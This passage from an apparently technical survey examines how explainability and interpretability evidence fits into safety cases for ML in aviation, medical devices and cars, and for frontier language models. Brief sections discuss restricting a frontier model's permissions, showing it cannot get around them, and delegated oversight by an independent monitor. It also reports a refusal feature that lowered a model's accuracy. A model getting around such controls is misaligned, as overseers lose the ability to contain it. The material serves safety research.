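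where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.001, the true error rate is at most about 1.9 percentage points above the measured one. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 3.5 million images. Like Burton's failure rate, the bound holds only if the test images match real conditions, which is why the guidance puts so much weight on a declared operational design domain and on data that represent it.

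Nobody needs to look inside the network to calculate such a bound. But statistical testing alone is not enough, as Burton argued for cars and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) confirms for aircraft, so researchers have turned to formal verification. A tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof uses every relevant weight but does not explain why the network behaves as it does. It supports a strong claim about outputs if somebody can state the property precisely, as with "never turn towards an aircraft this close". Nobody can yet state "never deceive the user" that precisely.

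EASA calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. This ordering makes sense, because a heat map can accurately explain a badly trained detector without making it any safer. But learning assurance also depends on explainability, since explanation methods can expose errors that learning assurance has to correct. EASA also acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, so its framework includes separate measures to reduce the risk that remains when the network can't be fully understood.

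EASA also limits what machine learning systems may do. Aviation engineers grade components by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) down to D (minor). For now, EASA will not accept machine learning trained on labelled examples at levels A or B, and it will accept unsupervised learning only at level D.

*Explainable AI* (2026) argues for giving explanations a larger role. It contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding", in which certifiers examine both performance and explanations. It argues that relying on performance alone leaves unknown biases, poorly understood failures and narrow limits on where the results hold. The traffic cone example supports that argument. The proposal still keeps the performance tests, so the practical disagreement is over a model that performs very well but that nobody can explain. The European guidance allows approval of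 such a model for a less critical job with extra protections.

That compromise does not extend easily to frontier models. Learning assurance needs a declared domain, a specified function and data that represent both, and general-purpose models usually lack all three. If EASA is right about the order, explaining a frontier model's internals cannot make up for this, because there would be no established performance claim to reinforce. Still, when developers have no good specification, finding out what a model has learned may be the only way to discover which claims to test. Developers would then be using interpretability to help write the safety case, which is a more modest use than proving its top claim.

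### Rules and standards in draft

The concept paper is not binding. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists two later steps. On 10 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed AI trustworthiness specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first part of a two-stage proposal. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The conference paper's standard for explanations is flexible: they should suit "the safety and operational context".

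Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may run with a person watching remotely or with nobody present, according to EASA (2026). Comments closed on 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, reports that they keep the division between explanations for developers and explanations for operators. The chapters place artificial general intelligence outside what regulators can certify at present but include large language models. Off-the-shelf models may be acceptable under strict limits on criticality and after careful performance tests. A frontier model might therefore be used in an aircraft or control centre, but as a bounded component with a declared function.

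Operational explanations are a problem at Level 3 because the system has no end user to receive them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. The people approving this arrangement would need good evidence about both systems beforehand, because no crew member could catch a misleading explanation in flight.

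The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also jointly drafting an aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and assuring machine learning. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, explains that the first issue of the standard covers models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed once in service, up to level C. Since nobody can read such a model or trace it to requirements, the drafters mainly seek to control the data, the development process and the measured performance. They describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

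This first issue does not cover human factors, so it will not specify what a crew should see. A separate report on human factors is also in draft. The main text may have changed since the presentation, as the first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is worried about a different omission. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft dwells on development processes rather than on the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics it wants applicants to address:

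- precision
- behaviour inside and outside the intended domain
- expected error
- level of confidence
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

An applicant could measure all of these without explaining the network's internals.

The FAA has agreed on how one neural network could comply with existing rules. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude in place of a slower algorithm. Collins's submission described the network and its intended use, the training data and process, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no heat maps or other explanations in their description of the submission. The function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Collins presumably also had the older algorithm's answers to compare with the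 network's. A developer who cites this precedent for a frontier model would need to find substitutes for the pilot's oversight and for this comparison.

Years earlier, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) had brought together specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway operator SNCF and other organisations. They named explainability as one of seven main challenges, separate from robustness and verifiability, but had no established way to prove that an explanation was correct. Without a way to prove this, an applicant can meet an objective to "document the methods" and still leave the assessor unsure whether to believe the results.

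Academic work at the time offered limited help. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that researchers mostly studied explainability, robustness, uncertainty and verification separately. A certifier has to combine them. For example, if a little haze completely changes the heat map explaining a detection but leaves the detection unchanged, the certifier needs to know whether the detector or the explanation is unstable.

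### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators have built their approach to medical devices around the expert who usually uses them. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. Most concern representative data, independent test sets, clinical testing and monitoring after release. Interpretability appears in the seventh, under which developers should consider whether people can interpret the output and should focus on how well the human and the model perform together. Under the ninth, users should receive clear information on matters such as intended use, performance in relevant groups of patients and known limitations.

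The same regulators published principles on transparency in June 2024. They define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. By this definition, a device whose inner workings nobody can explain may still be transparent if its maker is open about what it does, how well it works and for whom.

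The legal tests for selling a device are separate from these principles. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For novel devices, the maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Some categories also have detailed rules. The rule for software that reads scans and alerts a specialist to urgent cases requires a description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It also requires test results showing that the software works on its own and that it provides effective triage, for instance by getting urgent scans reviewed sooner. The description of the main components shows the FDA how the maker assembled the software, but it isn't evidence about which features a trained network uses.

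In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on submissions for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that makers describe the model and how they developed it, explain how they managed the data, and validate performance, including in relevant subgroups. It also discusses how to present information so that users understand it. An explanation feature is thus part of the user interface, and the maker may need to test whether clinicians use it correctly.

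Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, explainability can affect whether US law treats software that advises health professionals as a medical device. The Act exempts some of this software, but only if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, even if its output comes with explanatory heat maps.

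The exemption works well when the stated basis is something the doctor can check, such as a guideline and three laboratory values, but less well when it is the model's account of its own reasoning. Suppose a language model recommends a drug mainly because of a phrase in the referral letter, but gives a sensible justification citing the patient's kidney function. The doctor can check the kidney function and the guideline, and may rightly decide that the drug is suitable. The justification has helped with this decision, but it would be poor evidence in a safety case for the model because it doesn't show what caused the recommendation or what the model will do with the next referral letter.

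### General safety standards and York's guidance

In 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published TR 5469, a technical report on how AI fits with existing safety standards across industries. These standards include IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for cars. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify the required properties and find additional methods to achieve them. They cannot yet do this for Class III.

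A second scale describes how the system uses AI, from making automated decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety. On these two scales, a sign detector in a car's braking system would probably be Class II technology in a demanding role. A frontier model may be Class III technology, but using it to draft a maintenance newsletter requires no safety argument about its internals. If the same model controlled a chemical plant's shutdown valves, engineers would have no recognised set of methods for justifying that use.

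TR 5469 discusses transparency and explainability alongside other properties, including the degree of automation, the complexity of the environment, resistance to adversarial inputs and the maturity of the technology. This suggests that engineers may compensate for weakness in one property with strength elsewhere, such as a simple mechanical limit on what the AI can do. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and the IEC designed its successor project, TS 22440, to set requirements, with further parts for guidance and worked examples.

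Explainability also has its own document, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which catalogues methods for explaining models and their outputs. It sets explainability goals for users, developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by a system, and covers the system's life cycle from inception onwards. This gives safety engineers a common vocabulary and a way to check that they have chosen a method for the right reader. They cannot use it to establish whether a particular heat map is faithful to the network it describes, so citing it in a safety case would justify the choice of method but not the result.

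The University of York's guidance, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021), is closest to an actual safety case. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment, and each has a GSN pattern that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The requirements always address performance and robustness. No stage is devoted to explainability, so interpretability findings have to support one of the existing claims. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, ARP6983/ED-324 draws on AMLAS and the 2021 white paper, which may be one reason learning assurance looks so similar across them.

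### Helping an operator and proving a component safe

An explanation for operators supports a claim about how they behave, such as "controllers who see this display reject bad advice in time". The natural way to test this claim is a trial in which controllers work with and without the display, including cases where the advice is wrong. The explanation can leave out nearly everything about the network. A confidence score may be enough if the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

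An explanation offered as proof of safety supports a claim about the model, such as "the detector does not rely on the pole". The evidence has to show that the explanation is faithful to the model and covers the conditions in the claim. A trial with controllers cannot show this, because inaccurate explanations sometimes improve people's decisions. In the table, only the entries for engineers and assessors concern claims of this kind.

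| Sector and document | Who it is for | When they get it | Is it required? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, engineering objectives from EASA | Engineers, certifiers, investigators | During development and after incidents | Expected, but the guidance is not binding | The model is free of certain biases and unintended behaviours |
| Aviation, operational objectives from EASA | Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers | During use, in time to act | Expected from Level 1B, but not binding | The user can understand the output and respond well |
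| Cars, ISO/PAS 8800 | Engineers | Mainly during development | No, the methods are in informative annexes | The network uses suitable features |
| Medical devices, FDA and partner regulators | Mainly clinicians and patients | Before and during use | Information on use and limitations is, but the model's logic generally is not | The user can use the device safely |
| General safety, TR 5469 | Engineers and assessors | During development | No | The technology suits its safety role |
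| General AI, TS 6254 from ISO/IEC | Users, developers, auditors, regulators and others | Throughout the system's life | No, unless another rule or contract calls for it | Depends on the reader's goal |
| Autonomous systems, AMLAS | Developers and safety-case reviewers | During development | No separate requirement | The model meets its performance and robustness requirements |

Frontier models increasingly work as agents on long tasks, often in large numbers, and nobody reads an explanation before each action. Their developers therefore cannot rely much on the claim that explanations help an operator, and need to support a harder claim about the model itself. Aviation regulators also lack enough proof about much simpler networks, so they keep those networks out of the most critical functions. A frontier developer could similarly restrict a model's permissions until the evidence about its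 internals improves. The safety case would then rest mainly on those restrictions, and the developer would have to show that the model cannot get around them.

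## Arguing that a model relies on the right factors

To rule out flaws such as a stop-sign detector relying on poles, developers can argue that a model uses the same factors an expert would. This argument suits medicine especially well because doctors often have written lists of the relevant factors.

Experts list the factors that should affect the output and those that should not. Engineers then use feature attribution to rank the factors that do affect it. If the ranking agrees with the experts' list, the developer claims that the model's good test results will hold in use. The reasoning is that a shortcut, such as recognising the make of one hospital's scanner, may stop working at another hospital, whereas a symptom should mean much the same at both.

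The claim depends on the ranking being faithful to the model, and some heat maps have failed basic tests of that. A ranking also measures only how much a factor matters, not whether the model uses it correctly. For example, a model could give great weight to blood pressure but treat dangerously high pressure as a good sign. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports that engineers often used attribution as a sanity check on their own models and did not show the scores to end users. They also found heat maps hard to combine across many images, which makes claims about a whole model harder to support.

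### A model for taking patients off ventilators

Doctors in intensive care have to decide when a patient on a ventilator is ready to have the breathing tube removed (extubation). They may have to put the tube back urgently if they remove it too early, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict whether a patient would be ready for extubation in the next hour. They used MIMIC-III, a database of American intensive-care records, and gave the model 25 inputs, including age, heart rate and ventilator settings.

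Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model by AUC-ROC, the probability that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen patient from one group against one from the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over its input, scored 0.923, so it put about 8% of such pairs in the wrong order. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and can usually be read directly by people, scored 0.827, so it put about 17% in the wrong order. The researchers chose the network and used separate methods to explain it.

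Their first explanation method concerned the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early, and a model trained on these cases might learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these cases and one without them. Overall accuracy differed only slightly, so the team picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The patient should have stayed on ventilation, but the network trained with these cases predicted that the patient was ready to have the tube removed.

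To find the training cases behind this error, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training case counted slightly more. For a training case *z* and a test case *t*, the influence is

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *L* is the loss (the measure of error used in training), ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving *z* more weight would make the prediction for *t* worse. This saves engineers from retraining the network once for every patient they might remove.

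Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more made the prediction worse than improved it. The team therefore left these patients out of the training data. That decision seems sensible if the original doctors had acted too early, since the model would then learn the wrong answer from their records. The influence scores add only a little support, however. They concern one test patient, chosen because the two networks' predictions differed. The hospital will still admit patients whose extubation is likely to fail, so the final test data should include them.

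### Checking the factors and the margin for error

The team then asked whether the network used clinically meaningful factors, a goal they call clinical association. They preferred a ranking of factors to extracted rules because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on an exact rule. They used DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and assigns the difference to the input factors. They averaged the resulting scores over the whole dataset.

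The top factor was a scale of agitation and sedation, followed by the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking agreed well with a published weaning checklist and with the clinicians the team consulted.

However, an average can hide a serious problem. If gender decided the prediction for one patient in a hundred, its average score might still be near zero. The ranking also depends on the choice of reference patient. Jia and colleagues used the lowest value of every input, which describes a patient with the lowest heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings in the data all at once. Repeating the ranking with a more typical patient would show how much this choice matters.

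A factor on the experts' list can still be a shortcut, and comparing the network's ranking with the list would not reveal this. Doctors choose the ventilator mode, and some modes are unsuitable for patients starting to breathe on their own. A change of mode may therefore indicate that doctors are already preparing to remove the tube. If so, the network is partly predicting the doctors' next decision, and it could perform worse in a hospital where doctors wait for its advice before changing the mode.

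To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case that change the model's answer. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, where any score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A tool called DiCE found three altered versions of her record that lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. The smallest alteration changed five of the 25 inputs. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient, since no single odd reading seems able to reverse the advice. They add that a robustness score would require many more patients.

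DiCE is also designed to produce varied and plausible examples, so it may have missed a smaller change that would reverse the prediction. All three versions lowered the same pressure setting, changed the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial. The next test is to change only those three inputs, or the breathing trial alone. A reversal would not necessarily mean the model is at fault, because a successful breathing trial is a good reason to reconsider ventilation.

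### Where the explanations enter the safety case

Jia and colleagues put their results into a partial GSN argument, which runs roughly as follows.

- Goal: The model meets the requirement for timely extubation.
  - Strategy: argue over the phases of development.
    - Goal: The data are suitable (left undeveloped).
    - Goal: The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability.
      - Solution: AUC-ROC scores for the six models.
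    - Goal: Training reflects the safety requirement (partly developed).
      - Solution: influence analysis of the failed extubations.
    - Goal: Verification and validation show that the model meets the requirement.
      - Goal: The software is correctly built (left undeveloped).
      - Goal: The model performs well.
        - Solution: AUC-ROC scores.
      - Goal: The model is robust (partly developed).
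        - Solution: counterfactuals for one patient.
      - Goal: The model has a valid clinical association.
        - Solution: factor ranking, with support from clinicians and the literature.

The full version has a separate goal, under both robustness and clinical association, stating that the explanation method was a reasonable choice. This is useful, but a reasonable method can still give a wrong result for a particular network. The team could have tested the ranking by scrambling the top-ranked inputs and checking that this reduced performance more than scrambling the low-ranked ones.

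Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not enough on their own. An explanation describes what a model does, and clinicians still have to judge whether it should do that. They add that a hospital would often need clinical trials before using such a model, and no hospital had used theirs. Their argument also leaves open questions that no explanation could settle, such as whether the data are complete and whether the software is built correctly.

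### The case for using only interpretable models

In the 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this approach and urges developers to use interpretable models instead. As Jia and colleagues recount her argument, an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. With a small logistic regression, a reviewer can read the weights that produce the prediction, so nobody has to show that a separate explanation is faithful.

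Jia and colleagues agree that developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as a less interpretable one. But they argue that performance also matters for safety, and that their network performed clearly better. They add that a supposedly interpretable model can be hard to follow when it has many inputs of different kinds.

Their figures do not settle the dispute. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.748, while a single tree scored 0.808. Forests usually do better than single trees, so more careful tuning might have changed the comparison. The team also left out generalised additive models, which they list as interpretable and which can capture curved relationships that logistic regression misses. Before accepting an opaque network for a decision like this, an assessor could fairly ask for a serious attempt to build the best interpretable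 alternative.

Nobody can build a readable model with the same range of abilities as a frontier model, so Rudin's rule, applied strictly, would keep frontier models out of high-stakes decisions altogether. That seems right for a task such as timing extubation, where a small model with 25 inputs can do the job and a general-purpose model would add new ways to fail. The rule is less convincing for finding security flaws in a large program, where refusing to use a frontier model could leave serious flaws undiscovered. A developer who used a frontier model for such a task would have to accept an imperfect explanation or build the safety case on other evidence.

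### Tracing the factors in a language model

The ventilator network's inputs were named variables, but a language model's input is text. Ranking the words in a prompt by importance may do little to explain why the model gave its answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the factors inside the model, including some that don't appear in the prompt.

Most language models contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using a few active features at a time. When they put it in place of the MLPs, they had a "replacement model" with parts that people can often label. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution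 graph, whose arrows run from the words of the prompt through the features to the next piece of the answer. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s*, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can rank what activated it.

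In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. In one prompt, they described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

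The word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the prompt, but features for it were active inside the model. Pregnancy was by far their strongest input, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. An obstetrician would probably also put pregnancy and blood pressure first. Other features represented disorders of the bile system, a plausible alternative diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. This experiment is stronger evidence than the ventilator ranking because the researchers changed an internal factor and saw the expected change in the output.

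In another, less clear case, a man of 45 had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses or had some other reason for its answer. A doctor marking only the model's answers would probably have accepted them in both cases.

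### How much the tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A safety case that used such graphs would therefore have to report every prompt the developer tried. If it showed only the ones that worked, an assessor could learn little about the rest, which may well involve the most complicated reasoning.

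Other measures of coverage are narrower. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original in 50% of test cases. They used only cases the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still reports about 50%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%. These numbers don't measure what percentage of a model's reasoning researchers understand.

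On an individual prompt, the graph reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the researchers add "error nodes" that absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Nobody can interpret these nodes. In one disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. An assessor of a safety case would care a great deal about such a prompt.

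*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs cannot show that a replacement model works like the original, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Ameisen and colleagues had conceded that they could not guarantee that the mechanisms matched. They trained the transcoder to match the original's MLP outputs layer by layer, which narrows the range of possible mechanisms, and they tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The strength of influence between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But predictions were much less accurate many layers after a change. The objection is therefore weaker for a single tested link than for a long chain of reasoning read from a graph.

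Researchers may eventually not need a replacement model. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the company Goodfire has reported that ordinary neurons are easier to interpret than people assumed, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. If this also holds for frontier models, investigators could trace factors through the model's own neurons.

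The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why the model moved information from one position in the text to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to a feature that responds to text following the label "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. It took further investigation to find separate features that seem to mark the correct option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns too.

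Scale is another obstacle. Each graph explains one token of an answer, and a trained researcher can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, with more time needed for follow-up tests. At that rate, checking one token for each of 10,000 referral letters would take at least 10,000 hours. AI systems could interpret many of the graphs, but the developer would then have to show that those interpretations were reliable.

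A full account of a model's mechanisms is no longer the top priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of unwanted behaviour. Investigating a model's behaviour often depends on finding out "what contextual factors drove its decisions". Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). For a safety case, this favours testable claims about particular decisions over a claim that a model generally reasons as experts do.

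### Where experts can write the list

The argument can work for a frontier model if the developer limits the model to a narrow job with known factors. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to suggest follow-up questions for pregnant patients. Obstetricians can list the symptoms and measurements that should matter, and engineers can write thousands of patient descriptions that differ in one fact at a time. If the model stops asking about preeclampsia when the blood pressure is changed to normal, but not when the patient's name is changed, the hospital has direct evidence that the model relies on blood pressure and not on the name. Circuit tracing can help with cases where the answers look right but the reason is unclear.

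A narrow coding task could meet the same condition. If a model checks whether a program passes unsafe user input to a database, security engineers can say that the path of the data should affect the verdict and that a comment reading "already reviewed" should not. They can add or remove the comment and see whether the verdict changes. Listing the right factors is much harder if the same model designs the whole program, because good engineers may disagree about which considerations should decide the design.

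Sometimes experts know what makes an answer correct but not whether the model should give it. In preliminary results from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal that drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Weakening one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

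A chemist could say that the user's intentions don't affect which answer is true. Whether they should affect what the model says is a policy question, and a developer might want the model to refuse openly rather than give a wrong answer. The tracing identified a factor that mattered, but agreement with a list of chemical facts could not show that the model had used that factor properly.

For most of what frontier models do, from research mathematics to long tasks as agents, no expert could write a complete list of the right factors. A model may also find a sound method that no expert has considered, and comparing it with the experts' list would then count against it. Developers can more easily list factors that should never matter, such as a customer's ethnicity in a loan decision or the chance of a higher score from an automated grader. If investigators find that a model relies on such a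 factor, and confirm this by changing the factor, they have good evidence of a fault. Finding no such factor is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problems, a safety case could make only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous, because they might well have missed the problem.

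## Arguing from human concepts found inside a network

Experts who cannot list every factor behind a good answer can often name a few concepts that a competent system needs. A network that reads speed-limit signs has to tell digits apart, and one that detects pedestrians should treat an arm as a sign that somebody is there. In 2020, two engineers at the car-parts supplier Continental proposed looking for such concepts inside a network and using the results in a safety case. They wanted to check whether a network represents the right concepts and combines them sensibly, whereas the ventilator team had ranked its network's inputs.

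### A direction for each concept

A probe for the concept "arm" gives each image a score based on *h*, the list of activations in one layer:

score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one per activation, and *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation times its weight. The number *b* sets the threshold, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If *h* = (2, 0.5, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1, then *w*·*h* + *b* is 2 and the score is 0.88. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as the activations move in that direction. If the score tracks the concept on new images, researchers call *w* a concept embedding or concept activation vector.

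*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) traces most current methods to two earlier ones. TCAV finds a direction that separates whole images with a concept from images without it, while Net2Vec marks the part of the image where the concept appears. Earlier researchers tried to match each concept to a single neuron or filter, which works badly when a network spreads the information over many of them.

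A probe can read a concept out of a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept. For example, rain changes a whole picture, so a probe could probably detect it in a stop-sign detector's activations even if the later layers ignored it. One test of use is the derivative ∇*f*(*h*)·*w*, which measures how fast an output *f* changes when the activations *h* move slightly along the concept's direction *w*. A derivative of zero means very small movements have no effect, though larger ones might. Researchers can test larger movements by changing the activations and running the rest of the network.

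### The argument for ISO 26262

Markus Borg, a software engineering researcher, asked what happens when the link from a safety requirement to its software ends in a neural network. In a contribution to Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, Borg listed the weights, the architecture and individual training examples among the possible endpoints. The link could also end in a concept embedding. For example, engineers could link the requirement to distinguish speed limits to the directions for individual digits.

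Schwalbe and Schels (2020) built a GSN template around this idea in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. The relevant part is roughly as follows.

- Goal: The network is unlikely to contain systematic faults.
  - Strategy: argue over the methods of finding faults.
    - Goal: The network performs safely on a representative test set.
    - Goal: The network withstands relevant disturbances to its input.
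    - Goal: The network uses correct concepts and relations.
      - Goal: It uses the essential concepts.
        - Solution: concept analysis and enforcement, supported by attribution and visualised features.
      - Goal: It applies sensible reasoning.
        - Goal: It includes expert knowledge.
          - Solution: enforced rules or formal verification.
        - Goal: The rules that engineers extract from it are sensible.
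          - Solution: rule extraction.

They include the branch on concepts because they doubt, as Burton later did, that tests alone can provide enough confidence. They use "sensible" to mean that experts judge the network's internal structure to be useful or necessary for the job.

Engineers would choose the concepts, perhaps from the software that generates synthetic street scenes, and write rules about them, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" or "detection does not depend on the colour of clothing". A formal verification tool would check the rules, and engineers would retrain the network if any failed. But the tool cannot prove a rule containing "usually" until somebody replaces that word with a number or a list of exceptions. A successful proof would cover only the network's scores for "head" and "pedestrian". If the "head" direction also responds to footballs, the proof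 is still valid but is much weaker evidence of road safety.

Schwalbe and Schels also propose modularisation, or splitting a trained network at a layer whose outputs people can interpret. The first part would turn an image into concepts, and the second would turn the concepts into a decision. Engineers would remove weak connections, cut the network in two, retrain the parts if necessary and assess each separately. Modularisation belongs to the process side of the template because it is meant to keep the safety argument manageable as networks grow. It would also give engineers the kind of software units discussed in Annex F of PAS 8800.

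The split is only useful if the named concepts carry everything that passes between the two parts. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues describe a known problem with concept bottleneck models, which have a layer of neurons that each stand for a named concept. During training, these neurons can pick up extra information that improves accuracy, which is called concept leakage. For example, a score of 0.71 for "digit 3" instead of 0.70 might encode the colour of the sign. Engineers who tested the second part with scores that lack this extra information would then miss some of what it receives on the road.

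### Looking for the digit 3

Schwalbe and Schels trained a small network on 15 classes from the German traffic-sign collection to show that the analysis was feasible. The network classified 98.2% of signs correctly. They then searched the third of its four convolutional layers for the digits on five kinds of speed-limit sign. Their concept classifier used a window three activations wide and four high, because a smaller window might cover only half a digit, and the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

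They measured how well the marked area matched the digit's true position by dividing the overlap between the two by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. For the digit 3, the best training method averaged 0.473 over ten runs. If the two areas were equal in size, that score would mean about 64% of each overlapped the other, so the classifier found roughly the right place but did not outline the digit well.

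The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the concept classifier. The best method scored only 0.094 when they left out a preliminary training stage, and the lowest score of any method was 0.011. An assessor who saw only the low scores might conclude that the network had no concept of a 3, when in fact the search had failed to find it. A developer can also try many methods and report the best result, so the assessor should ask for a score on images the developer didn't use to choose the method.

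Even a high overlap score needs a further argument to connect it to safety. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) shows this for pedestrian detectors, defining a detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole person. Under this definition, a box that contains the whole person but is 50% larger than the correct box is safe and scores 0.67, while a box that cuts off a tenth of the correct area is unsafe and scores 0.9. Schwalbe and Schels set no minimum overlap for counting a network as having the concept.

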